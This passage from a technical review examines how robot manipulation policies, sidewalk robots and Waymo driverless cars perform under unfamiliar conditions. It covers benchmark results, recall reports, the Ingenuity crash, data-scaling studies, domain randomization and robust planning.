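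Zhang and colleagues also tested whether the timing of a camera change matters by rerunning the 1,000 camera cases with the camera already moved when the task began. X-VLA succeeded in 68.2% of runs with the original view, 12.4% when the view changed midway and 1.3% when it was different from the start. For π0.5 the figures were 79.5%, 55.3% and 51.3%. Both policies did better with the midway change than with the early one, probably because the arm had already come close to the object while the view was familiar. X-VLA completed 106 cases with the original view and with the midway change but failed them with the early one. In 74 of those failures, the gripper never came within 18 cm of the object.

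In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, LingBot-VA did better when the camera changed during the task than when it was different from the start, possibly because a late change leaves less of the task to do under the new conditions. But when the object itself moves, the progress the robot has already made can be no longer useful.

### Forty-two shifts and seventeen policies

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* covers many more kinds of change than *LIBERO-MAX*, but on only eight test tasks. Under normal conditions, its seventeen policies succeeded in 63.8% to 98.5% of runs. Their average success rates ranged from 33.9% to 71.2% across the 22 static shifts, and from 35.3% to 81.8% across the 20 runtime shifts. The mean loss was about 32 percentage points for static shifts and 26.5 for runtime shifts. The two lists contain different changes, so the smaller loss doesn't show that runtime shifts are easier.

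| Policy | Normal conditions | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| Cosmos Policy | 97.5% | 70.8% | 72.2% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 58.9% | 64.6% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |
| π0 | 63.8% | 38.6% | 35.3% |

The top five policies in the table score within 1.4 points of each other under normal conditions but are more than 15 points apart under either kind of shift. π0.5 scores below all five under normal conditions, but above FastWAM and OpenVLA-OFT when conditions change. An engineer who chose the policy with the best standard score would know little about how well it performs in an unfamiliar scene.

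One static shift made nearly every policy fail almost every time. It changes the timing of control for the whole task, for example by adding a fixed delay, changing how often the robot plans, or changing how many of its planned actions it carries out. Fifteen of the seventeen policies succeeded in 5% of these runs or fewer, and nine of them never succeeded. The exceptions were X-VLA, which succeeded in 71.7% of runs, and LingBot-VA, which succeeded in 86.7%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* doesn't establish why these two did better.

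This test changes what a command does or when it takes effect, but the scene looks normal, so a check for unfamiliar images would find nothing at the start. π0.5 succeeded 87.5% of the time when the delay spiked temporarily during the task, compared with 0.8% when the timing changed permanently. Lazzati and colleagues found that policies can work very well with old images, but they had trained those policies with the delay.

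This single shift also lowers the averages. Without it, MolmoAct2's static average would be about 75% instead of 71.2%.

### Do the policies use what they see after a change?

A robot can respond to a runtime shift only if it uses the new images. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested this by freezing the camera images of five policies just before the change, for about an eighth of the steps that a task normally takes. The policies then acted on an outdated picture for that time. The comparison needs four success rates: with live and with frozen images, after a change and without one. The *feedback gain* is

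(live − frozen, after a change) − (live − frozen, without a change)

A negative gain therefore means that live images help less after a change than they normally do, not that they are useless. For example, when the object moved, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 5.4% of runs with live images and 0% with frozen ones. With nothing changed, it succeeded in 97.1% with live images and 45.6% with frozen ones. Live images raised success by 5.4 points in the first case and 51.5 points in the second, so the gain is −46.1 points.

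The average gain over all runtime shifts was negative for all five policies, from −4.1 points for π0.5 to −19.8 for OpenVLA-OFT. These averages are weaker evidence than they look, because a low success rate almost guarantees a large negative gain. For example, if a policy succeeds only 5.4% of the time after a change, live images can't have helped it by more than 5.4 points.

In some tests, policies did better with frozen images than with live ones. When an obstacle appeared on the arm's path, Cosmos Policy succeeded in 9.0% of runs with live images and 50.0% with frozen ones, and π0.5 succeeded in 21.1% and 41.3%, respectively. When the camera moved, π0.5 succeeded in 16.3% of runs with live images and 38.8% with frozen ones. Good's theorem rules this out for an agent that uses free information correctly, so these policies must have used the new images badly.

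Live images can also help. After the simulator made the arm drop the object at a new spot, π0.5 succeeded 65.3% of the time with live images and 19.4% with frozen ones. So how well the policy uses new images depends on the kind of change, which its average gain of −4.1 points doesn't show.

### Does it help to look more often?

Most of these policies carry out several actions before they process a new image. Both studies tested whether processing images more often reduces the loss in performance, and neither found that it does in general.

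Zhang and colleagues varied how many actions four policies took between new images. X-VLA's success rate in runs with a mid-task change fell from 39.2% with a new image every 16 actions to 10.8% with one every two actions. π0.5 also did a little worse with more frequent images, while GR00T N1.7 and Fast-WAM did best at intermediate frequencies. In all 18 settings, the success rate was 11.1 to 23.0 percentage points lower with the change than without it.

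The smallest of these gaps, 11.1 points, occurred when X-VLA took a new observation every two actions. X-VLA also succeeded least often in that setting, so the smallest drop would have been a poor basis for choosing a setting. When X-VLA and GR00T N1.7 took observations more often, they also predicted fewer actions at a time, so the test changed two things at once for these two policies.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* tested five policies on five demanding changes, such as a moved target or a blocked path, while keeping the number of actions in each predicted chunk fixed. Average success was 21.6% when the robot finished each chunk before looking again, 24.1% when it looked again halfway through, and 19.2% when it looked again after an eighth of the chunk. FastWAM and Cosmos Policy did better with shorter intervals between looks, and Anchor-Align did better with longer ones.

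This is roughly what one would expect from the earlier results on action chunks. But actions chosen before the change can't be the whole problem. For the six policies with detailed records in *LIBERO-MAX*, the robot carried out only two to seven or eight of these actions on average after the change before it observed the scene again. In 13 runs, a policy failed without carrying out any old actions after the camera shifted, although it had succeeded when the camera was already shifted at the start.

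### When several things change at once

Real changes rarely occur alone, so *LIBERO-Pro2.0* also tested combinations of shifts. One combination changed the colour of an object and made the opening that the object had to fit into tighter and differently placed. The five policies in this test succeeded in 69.6% to 87.5% of runs with the new opening alone and 86.7% to 99.2% with the new colour alone. With both changes, every policy's success rate fell to between 9.2% and 12.9%.

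If the two changes caused failures independently, multiplying the success rates under each would roughly predict the success rate under both. For π0.5 that gives 0.70 × 0.925, or about 65%, but the actual rate was 12.5%. A colour change that barely lowers the success rate on its own seems to lower it sharply when combined with a second change.

These results may not be entirely due to the policies. Five quite different policies all scored close to one in eight, and there are eight test tasks. This could happen if one task stayed easy and the other seven became almost impossible, perhaps because of how the two changes interact in the simulator. Also, π0.5 succeeded 19.8% of the time when something blocked the place where the object had to go, but 73.8% of the time when the simulator also knocked the arm's joints out of position. A second disturbance shouldn't help that much, so the combined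 test probably differs from the single one in some other way. The six rounds of human review covered the 1,648 task instances with a single shift.

Other combinations are less puzzling. All five policies succeeded in more than 73% of runs when an object's size and the table's texture changed together. π0.5 succeeded in 76.9% of runs when the receiving object moved and 65.3% when the arm dropped what it was carrying, but only 22.9% when both happened. It seems safe to conclude that success under single changes doesn't guarantee success under several, but how far success rates fall is uncertain.

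### Does one type of policy hold up better?

Several of the newest policies are *world-action models* (WAMs), which learn to predict both what to do and how the scene will develop, often as video. They do not consistently do better or worse than VLAs after a shift, so these results don't show whether learning to predict helps or hurts when conditions change. In *LIBERO-MAX*, the three highest success rates after a change belong to VLAs (MolmoAct2, π0.5 and DM0.5), the next two belong to WAMs, and the rest of the ranking is mixed. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, the WAM LingBot-VA did best under runtime shifts and the VLA MolmoAct2 did best under static ones. Two policies that *LIBERO-Pro2.0* classes as designed for robustness, Anchor-Align and RIPT-VLA, scored below π0.5 under both kinds of shift.

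These results don't isolate the effect of the design, because the policies also differ in size, training data and the number of actions they take between images. In the main test of *LIBERO-MAX*, for instance, X-VLA carried out 30 actions before each new image and MolmoAct2 carried out ten. A fair comparison would train both types on the same data and have them take the same number of actions between images.

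The loss also depends on the details of the change, such as where an obstacle is placed. *LIBERO-MAX* placed an obstacle near the object that the arm was reaching for, and the policies' success rates fell by only 2 to 8 points. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* placed one on the route along which the arm would carry the object, with another way around, and π0.5's success rate fell by about 72 points. The task was still possible, because LingBot-VA succeeded in more than 90% of the runs with the blocked route. Even within *LIBERO-MAX*, π0.5's success rate differed by 35.6 points between two versions of the camera shift, although the two versions used different scenes.

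The studies also overlap. *LIBERO-MAX* takes its scenes from *LIBERO-Plus* and *LIBERO-PRO*, and all of them use the same simulated arm and the same few dozen tasks. Their shared finding that camera shifts and moved objects do a lot of harm is therefore weaker evidence than the same finding from tests on different robots would be. None of them includes a mobile robot choosing a route, and some changes in *LIBERO-MAX* happen more abruptly than they would in a real kitchen. Zhang and colleagues used a program to check that the changed scenes were physically valid, but people had not finished confirming that the tasks were still possible.

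### Physical robots

Tests on real robots avoid the problems of simulation, but they seldom measure how much performance a policy loses when conditions change. Physical runs can't be repeated exactly, so the paired design of *LIBERO-MAX* is hard to copy. Small experiments, such as Xing and colleagues' test of π0 with swapped camera angles, show that the loss also occurs on real robots. The larger studies mostly rank policies against each other in varied places.

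In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), people at seven universities tested seven policies on the same type of robot arm. They chose their own scenes and tasks, ran two policies one after the other from the same starting conditions, and judged which did better without knowing which was which. The study comprises 612 such comparisons and 4,284 runs. Running every policy on every task gave a reference ranking, and the ranking from the comparisons matched it more closely than the usual single-site testing did. This supports testing in many places, but a ranking doesn't measure how much worse a policy performs than it did in familiar conditions.

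*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, compared five VLAs and three general-purpose AI agents in offices, libraries, parks, homes, food courts and factories. It included 5,699 blinded comparisons at 124 sites between September 17 and October 28, 2026, and no system was trained for the particular task. The general-purpose agents did about as well as the specialised VLAs, but none of the systems completed tasks reliably.

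They also trained the VLAs on 20 tasks, five for each of four robots: a cheap arm, a research arm, a two-armed robot and a walking humanoid. Each task had 100 demonstrations. GR00T N1.7 ranked first on the cheap arm, and π0.5 ranked first on the research arm and the two-armed robot. Kendall's W, which measures agreement between rankings, was 0.24 across the four robots. Identical rankings would score 1 and four unrelated rankings would score 0.25 on average, so a policy's rank on one robot was almost no help in predicting its rank on another. With so few policies and tasks, chance may account for some of the disagreement.

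On the humanoid, no policy completed any of the five tasks, and average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. Distribution shift is probably not the main cause, because Nguyen and colleagues recorded the demonstrations at the test site, with the same robot and in the same surroundings. The tasks were too hard for these policies after 100 demonstrations. In homes and factories, some failures come from unfamiliar conditions and some would have happened anywhere, but we can't tell which are which because the study has no matching runs in familiar places.

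The policies' rankings without task-specific training also poorly predicted their rankings after it, on all three robots that had both. An engineer who wants to know which policy will work for a particular robot and building therefore has to test the policies on that robot in that building.

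## What has happened when driverless cars and other robots met unfamiliar conditions?

In a simulator, researchers know exactly what they changed before a robot failed. When a driverless car fails on a public road, outsiders can see what it did but seldom learn which part of its software was responsible.

Much of the public evidence from 2026 concerns Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, which operates in 15 American cities. When a company finds a safety defect in its vehicles, it files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). For a driverless car, a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the car may drive. Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank in its reports on flooding, construction zones and school buses, so readers have to infer the cause from the rest of each report.

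The cases below run roughly from delay to danger.

### Flooded streets

Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on November 18, 2026. Several Waymo cars could not get through and caused traffic jams, according to *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (Campbell, 2026). One car blocked a flooded intersection and another sat disabled elsewhere in the city, according to *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026), an entry in a register of robot incidents that draws on press reports. Waymo said it had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet in advance. It paused the whole Bay Area service at about 11 a.m. Press reports don't establish whether the cars stopped on purpose or the water disabled them.

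More is known about an earlier flood. On April 20, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Unlike the delivery robot in the glass corridor, the car had a warning, but its response was too weak.

The report doesn't explain why. The software may have underestimated the chance that the water was too deep, or the harm of driving into it, or it may have followed a fixed rule to slow down for water. The car's behavior would look the same from outside in all three cases. If entering deep water is 1,000 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the car should stop whenever the chance of deep water exceeds about one in a thousand.

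On the same day, Waymo began keeping its cars off faster roads at times and places with a high risk of flooding. It recalled 3,791 cars and began work on a permanent fix. The limits were for faster roads, so they may not have applied to the streets where cars got stuck in November. Before the next storms, Waymo paused its Bay Area service from 4 a.m. on November 23. KJLH's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026) quotes the company's reasons, which included the storm forecast and unusually high tides. Like the corridor robot's policy of always looking first, the pause avoids the worst outcome but gives up the trips that would have gone well.

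### A blackout that affected every car at once

On December 20, 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and Waymo cars stopped at intersections and held up traffic. Waymo explained a few days later that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that the requests piled up, and cars waited in the road for answers.

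The cars had a reasonable rule for dark traffic lights and a fallback for uncertain cases. The fallback failed because it had limited capacity and the blackout made many cars need it at once. If 1,000 cars each send one request for help every ten hours, and each request takes a worker three minutes, five workers can handle the average load. If a blackout makes every car send a request every ten minutes, the same fleet needs 300 workers.

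Testing one car at a time would not reveal this problem. It arises because errors share a cause, as did the delivery robot's failures, which clustered in glass buildings. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power failures, so that they could cross dark intersections with less hesitation, and would revise a confirmation procedure it had designed for a smaller fleet.

### A helicopter over smooth sand

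Robots without a learned policy can also fail in unfamiliar conditions, as NASA's small Mars helicopter Ingenuity did. Engineers designed its navigation method by hand. The software estimated the helicopter's speed by tracking pebbles and other visible features across images from a downward-facing camera. This method assumes that the ground has enough features to track.

NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity navigated by tracking visible features on the ground, which worked over the flat, pebbly terrain where NASA had planned up to five test flights. The helicopter performed so well that it made 72 flights over almost three years. By January 18, 2024, it had reached an area of steep sand ripples with few visible features. On a short flight straight up and down, the software ran out of features to track after about 20 seconds. The helicopter landed hard, its rotor blades broke, and it never flew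 again.

NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory investigated the accident with AeroVironment, which had helped build the helicopter, and reported the results in December 2024. Flight data showed that the software had too few features to track, and photographs indicated that the helicopter was moving sideways too fast when it touched down. The investigators thought it most likely hit the slope of a ripple and tilted so quickly that the forces snapped the blades. They had no witness or flight recorder, and said other sequences of events were possible.

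This was a covariate shift, because the laws of motion were the same over sand as over pebbles but a previously rare kind of image became common. Engineers had written this assumption down, so the investigators knew where to look. If the policy had been learned, they would first have had to discover that the assumption existed.

### Closed freeway lanes

People on foot often work in closed freeway lanes, so a car that enters one at speed can kill someone. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 occasions in spring 2026 when Waymo cars drove into construction zones. Six were in Phoenix, on April 11 and 19, when the cars drove past ramp closure signs they did not recognise. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars responded to closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones closing a lane. A passenger in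 one of them told The Washington Times (2026) that the lanes all seemed to be merging as the car approached.

Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips again and decided in June to recall 3,871 cars. According to its report, the software gave too much priority to avoiding other dangers on the freeway, did not recognise the construction zone, or both. Failing to recognise the zone is an error in the car's estimate of its surroundings, but a car that recognises the zone and enters it to avoid something else may have an accurate estimate and weigh the dangers wrongly, which a better camera won't fix.

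The software update addressed both faults. It improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made the car slow down when it might be in one. Waymo also changed how it handled construction it knew about in advance, and made more remote help available. Because Waymo made these changes together, even a complete success would not have shown which fault had caused the entries. Waymo began resuming freeway trips on June 25.

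The problem came back, with Waymo's later recall documents listing eight incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9 (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting November 11. It called them an "imminent hazard to public safety" and told KQED that the new incidents happened after the restrictions and corrections made since May 18 (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

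The DMV also cited a Waymo car that tried to pass a *traffic break* on Interstate 280. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold back the traffic behind it. There may be no cones or signs. An empty lane usually means that a car can go, but here the lane is empty because the police are keeping it clear. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked its way. This resembles the concept shift of the locked doors, where a familiar sight called for a different action. The police car's movements did give a clue, however, and Hogan reports working out what to do when first encountering a traffic break.

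Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all its markets, and on November 19 it filed a recall of 4,488 cars over how they handle closed lanes. It reported no collisions or injuries from these incidents and was still working on a permanent fix. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban.

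Phil Koopman, a specialist in the safety of driverless cars, had already criticised Waymo's approach after the June recall. In *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes*, he pointed out that Waymo had restricted freeway driving and made operational changes after the Phoenix incidents, yet seven cars entered a construction zone a month later. The incidents in autumn strengthen this criticism. The June update may still have reduced the rate of entries, but the recall reports don't include the number of construction zones the cars passed before and after it, which is needed to compare the rates.

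Twelve of the 13 entries in spring happened on two days. Waymo's report doesn't establish whether the cars on each day met the same closure, but shared software would make such clusters likely, because a row of cones that misleads one car will probably mislead the next. Human drivers also make mistakes at construction zones, but they aren't all misled by the same things.

### Stopped school buses

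American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars stopped for such buses but then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains why in unusual detail.

Waymo's software had long included features to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and these features had not caused this problem before. In August 2025, a software update introduced a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and it drove the car forward to clear the way.

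In this case, an update to the car's own predictor changed the inputs to another part of its software, while the streets and buses stayed the same. A rule that had worked with the old predictions did harm with the new ones. Testing the predictor alone might not have revealed the problem, because predictions that are better on average can still lead to worse decisions. Waymo's report doesn't establish whether the predictor was a learned network, or whether its predictions about the buses were wrong.

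Waymo identified 12 traffic citations related to this behaviour and no collisions. Between November 5 and 17, 2025, it corrected all 3,067 affected cars to prioritise staying stopped for a school bus over clearing the way. It also changed how the cars behave near school buses in other ways.

The update did not end the violations. A complaint quoted by Government Technology describes a recording of a Waymo car passing a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed. Most of the violations it is looking at happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo's account of the first violations may still be correct, but if it is, either the update did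 not fully remove the fault Waymo described or the cars had another one that led to the same behaviour.

### An officer hidden from view

Waymo's other recall of November 19 also covered 4,488 cars and followed a collision. A police officer was directing traffic by hand, and a Waymo car followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view. Rivers describes the defect as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals. Waymo had finished updating the software on November 6. In its public statement, Waymo doesn't explain how the software had handled the hidden officer.

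A car in this position faces a partially observable problem. The officer's instruction is part of the state, and it usually remains in force when a van blocks the car's view of the officer. Suppose an officer who has told a car to wait has a 5% chance each second of waving it on. After four seconds without a view of the officer, the chance that the car should still wait is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. A car that tracks the probability that the instruction still applies would therefore keep waiting, but a car that uses only its current images may go back to following the traffic light if the officer isn't in them.

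The Waymo car may have had no memory of the officer, or it may, for example, have stored the instruction but given it too little weight or treated it as expired after a fixed time. Kadam and Parsa found that most VLAs use only the current time step, but Waymo's software is a different kind of system, so their finding may not apply to it.

Hogan lists other cases that a fixed rule would handle badly, such as a bystander who waves a car through a red light. To decide whether to obey, the car has to infer who the person is and why they are directing traffic.

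### How common are these failures?

Potter reports Waymo's own comparison of its cars with human drivers. Over the miles its cars have driven without a human driver, Waymo claims they had 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that caused injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance.

These figures and the recalls are compatible, because the figures are averages. Suppose that 1% of driving takes place in unusual conditions, and that human drivers crash equally often in usual and unusual ones. A car that has 90% fewer crashes than they do in usual conditions, but ten times as many in unusual ones, would have an overall rate of

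0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.2

times the human rate. It would be 80% safer on average, and half of its crashes would happen in 1% of its driving. These numbers are invented, and Waymo's cars may well be safer than human drivers in unusual conditions too. But an overall crash rate can't settle this either way.

Crash rates also leave out most of the incidents described here. A car that drives through a closed lane or passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone adds miles to Waymo's record but no crashes. The danger depends on how often a worker or a child is in the way, and a small number of events without a collision is weak evidence about that. If one in 20 entries into closed lanes would hit someone, 13 entries would still pass without a collision about half the time.

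The rates also reflect the limits that Waymo and its regulators place on the cars. When Waymo keeps its cars off freeways or pauses them in a storm, it avoids some of the miles on which they might have done badly. This is a legitimate way to make a service safer, but the resulting rates do not show how the same cars would perform without the limits.

The number of incidents is also hard to interpret because the fleet is growing. The school-bus recall covered 3,067 cars and the recalls a year later covered 4,488, an increase of 46%. With more cars in more cities, the fleet meets rare situations more often, so incidents can rise even if each car handles those situations as well as before. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) links the company's expansion to its cars still meeting situations they have no script for.

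The comparison is much less certain for deaths than for injuries. American drivers average a little over one death per 100 million miles, and Waymo's system passed 100 million miles only in July 2025. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a fair chance of causing no deaths over that distance.

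## Does training on wider or worst-case conditions solve the problem?

The delivery robot does badly between glass walls partly because only 10% of its training junctions had them. Its engineers could have recorded demonstrations in many more buildings, or simulated thousands of corridors with different walls and lighting. They could also have kept the same data and made the robot plan for the worst building it might plausibly enter.

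More varied training can improve the predictor. If practice among glass walls raised its accuracy there from 45% to 90%, its overall accuracy in the new office block would be 91.5%. The robot could then go straight in and drive 13.4 m per junction. Planning for the worst changes only how the robot acts on the predictions, so it looks at every junction and drives 16 m per junction.

### More places or more demonstrations?

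In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) measured how much a robot arm's performance in new surroundings improves with more varied training data. They recorded over 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and ran the resulting policies more than 15,000 times on real robots. Each policy learned a single task, such as pouring water from a bottle into a mug, and was tested in places or with objects that were not in its training data. Testers scored each stage of a run, and a perfect run earned 1.

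In *HubEgo-100K* (2026), which presents a collection of first-person videos of skilled work, the number of training environments mattered far more than the number of demonstrations. With one object per environment, the pouring score rose from 0.14 after training in one environment to 0.74 after training in sixteen. Training with four objects in each of the sixteen environments did no better (0.73). Extra demonstrations stopped helping at about 50 per environment.

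Lin and colleagues therefore chose 32 environments, each with its own object and 50 demonstrations. On four tasks in eight new environments, the policies succeeded in 85% to 92.5% of runs. For two of those tasks, four people collected all the data in one afternoon. Results varied a lot between environments, though, with a standard deviation of 10 to 19 percentage points.

The gap between the score and 1 shrank roughly as a power law,

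gap = β × N^(−α)

where N is the number of training environments and α and β are constants that the researchers fit to their results. Each doubling of N removes the same fraction of the remaining gap, so the first few environments bring large gains and later ones bring small gains. For placing a computer mouse on its pad, the policy scored 0.93 with 32 environments. The formula predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 environments, 37 times as many. Lin and colleagues fitted each power law to only six points and did not test this prediction.

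Besides varied demonstrations, the policies needed a vision network that had already learned from a large collection of images. When Lin and colleagues instead trained a network of the same size from scratch on the pouring demonstrations, the score fell from 0.90 to 0.03.

*π0.5* (2025), which introduced the VLA of that name, reports a similar experiment with a wheeled robot that does household chores. The developers varied the number of training locations from 3 to 104 and gave every version of the model the same number of distinct examples. Performance in unfamiliar mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. With 104 locations, the model did about as well as a version that had also trained in the test homes, so in this test, being in an unfamiliar home no longer reduced performance much.

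That result depended on data from other robots and from the web. Without them, the model did significantly worse even when it had trained in the test homes. In one test from Physical Intelligence's announcement of *π0.5* (2025), the robot had to move objects of unfamiliar kinds. It succeeded 94% of the time with all the data, 74% without the web data, and 31% without recordings of stationary robots in many other places. With all the data, it did worse on familiar kinds of objects (83%), so small differences in this test may not mean much.

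### A test on sidewalks

The small sidewalk robots in *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, by Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026), are the real robots in this research most like the delivery robot. People had steered such robots over the internet as a game, which produced 4,565 hours of usable recordings from 161 locations in 35 countries. Suomela and colleagues trained policies on parts of this data and tested them on routes in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana.

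| Training data | Interventions per 100 m | Distance before the first failure |
|---|---|---|
| 25 hours from the test location | 1.86 | 39 m |
| 3,600 hours from 153 other locations | 0.86 | 64 m |
| Both | 0.67 | 123 m |

The policy that had never been to the test locations did much better than the policies trained only there. The local policies tended to ignore the direction of the goal and repeat the route from their recordings, and one of the four only drove straight ahead. On short segments of the routes, the policy trained on broad data alone succeeded about as often as the one trained on both broad and local data. But adding local data nearly doubled the distance before the first failure. Each row is based on only twelve trips, so the size of this difference is uncertain, but the policy trained on broad data alone probably still did worse because the locations were unfamiliar.

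Suomela and colleagues then trained 21 policies with different numbers of locations and hours. More than about two hours per location brought almost no benefit. Doubling the number of locations reduced failures by about 15%, and the trend showed no sign of flattening at 64 locations, the most in this comparison.

A gain of 15% per doubling is slow. Under this power law, halving the failures takes about 21 times as many locations, and reducing them to a tenth takes about 23,000 times as many. Some locations are also more useful for training than others. Policies trained on one particular set of eight locations got stuck spinning in circles on the Kenyan route, but this stopped when more locations were added to the set.

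The most common failure was leaving the route, for example by taking a wrong turn at an intersection. The policy had no map or memory, and Suomela and colleagues note that such policies struggle with longer trips that require planning or exploring dead ends. Training on more locations can help a policy recognise the right turn, but without memory it still can't keep track of which turns it has tried.

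### Which kinds of variety help?

Several studies also found that variety in training helps more than volume. In *Real2Worlds2Real* (2026), extra demonstrations in the same simulated worlds gradually stopped helping a cup-stacking policy, but spreading a fixed number of demonstrations over more worlds kept improving its results on 100 unseen scenes. *RoboCasa365* (2026) compared training in 5, 25 and 2,500 simulated kitchens and found that more kitchens led to notable gains in new ones, which persisted after further training in those new kitchens. *Choose What to Manipulate* (2026) found steady but diminishing gains from increasing the number of training objects up to 16.

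*EgoVerse* (2026) reports that training on recordings of people in more scenes improved predictions in new scenes. This is weaker evidence because it measures error in predicted movements, which Lin and colleagues found often did not match how well a real robot performed.

The variety also has to be of the right kind. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) let a general-purpose policy practise many tasks at once. With enough varied tasks, it also got better at tasks it had not practised, especially when a critic's estimates guided the changes to the policy. They found that the practice tasks had to require many different approaches. More variety can also do harm, as it did when Xing and colleagues gave each task its own camera angles.

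### Randomized simulation

A simulator can produce varied conditions more easily than people can record them. In *domain randomization*, engineers randomly change the simulator's settings between runs. They may vary colours, lighting and camera positions, and physical properties such as friction, mass, motor strength and delays. If the range is wide enough, the real world should resemble one more variation.

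Image generators can now vary real recordings in a similar way. *Grounded-Dreamer* (2026) describes a method that changes the background, tablecloth and lighting in the first image of a recording and then generates the rest of the movement. When trained only on the original recordings, a diffusion policy succeeded 7.1% of the time in new surroundings, and π0.5 succeeded 16.4% of the time. Policies that also trained on the generated recordings succeeded much more often.

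Varying the colour of a wall in training teaches a policy to ignore the colour, because the right action stays the same. But the right action does depend on friction, which the camera usually can't show. Suppose the robot covers only a fraction g of each metre it commands, depending on the floor, and the simulator picks a g between 0.6 and 1 for each run. If a policy without memory assumes the middle value, g = 0.8, it commands 12.5 m to drive 10 m and ends up somewhere between 7.5 m and 12.5 m.

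A policy that receives its recent commands and the resulting movements as input can do better. If it commands 1 m and moves 0.7 m, then g is about 0.7, and it should command 13.3 m to cover the remaining 9.3 m. Nobody has to program this rule or supply the value of g, because runs in which the policy compensates for the slip earn more reward, so training favours policies that infer the friction from their recent history.

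Randomization can teach the delivery robot to look in the same way. A randomized simulator in effect creates an epistemic POMDP like that of Ghosh and colleagues, with a new hidden environment in each episode. Suppose half the simulated buildings have glass walls throughout and half have none, and the robot remembers how often its predictor has been right in the current building. A good rule is to look at the first two junctions. If the predictor was right both times, its chance of being right at the next is 86%, just above the 85% threshold, so the robot can stop looking until it takes a wrong turn. After any mistake by the predictor, it looks at every junction.

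| Policy on a trip with ten junctions | Ordinary building | Glass building |
|---|---|---|
| Never looks | 120 m | 320 m |
| Always looks | 160 m | 160 m |
| Looks twice, then decides | 136 m | 166 m |

The price of preparing for glass is an extra 16 m in an ordinary building.

In a 2025 study summarised in the review *Physical AI* (2026), Ai and colleagues varied the robot's body by training a policy on many computer-generated designs. Adding designs improved performance on unfamiliar bodies substantially more than adding data for the same designs. The best policy then controlled two real robots, the four-legged Unitree Go2 and the humanoid H1, without further training.

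Problems return when the real condition lies outside the training range. On a wet floor with g = 0.4, a policy that treats every floor as one of its training floors will assume g is at least 0.6. After it commands 1 m and moves 0.4 m, it commands 16 m for the remaining 9.6 m and stops 3.2 m short. A neural network that never trained on such a floor might happen to extrapolate correctly, or it might do something worse. Feedback limits the damage here because each further attempt covers two thirds of the remaining distance, but a legged robot that slips and falls may not get another attempt.

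How engineers randomize can also introduce a new assumption. The rule of looking twice works because each simulated building had the same walls throughout. If a real building has ordinary walls near the entrance and glass farther in, the robot will keep going without looking twice when it reaches the glass, until it makes its first wrong turn.

*LIBERO-Pro2.0* provides little evidence about hidden physics, because its 42 shifts leave mass, friction and stiffness unchanged. Agia's experiment is more relevant because it involved a hidden change of weight inside a bin, which made the policy fail every time.

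### Planning for the worst building

Domain randomization usually trains for the best average over the simulated conditions. A *robust decision problem* instead asks for the policy that does best in its worst environment:

maximize over π the minimum over P in U of V(π, P)

P is the probability of each next state after each action, V(π, P) is the expected total reward of policy π under P, and U is the set of possible P that the engineers want the robot to be ready for. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build U around a standard model of the environment. For each state and action, U contains all the probabilities that differ from the standard ones by at most σ, the largest share of probability that the standard model may assign to the wrong next states.

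The best robust policy satisfies a version of the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the values of the states that may follow:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min_P Σₛ′ P(s′) maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′)

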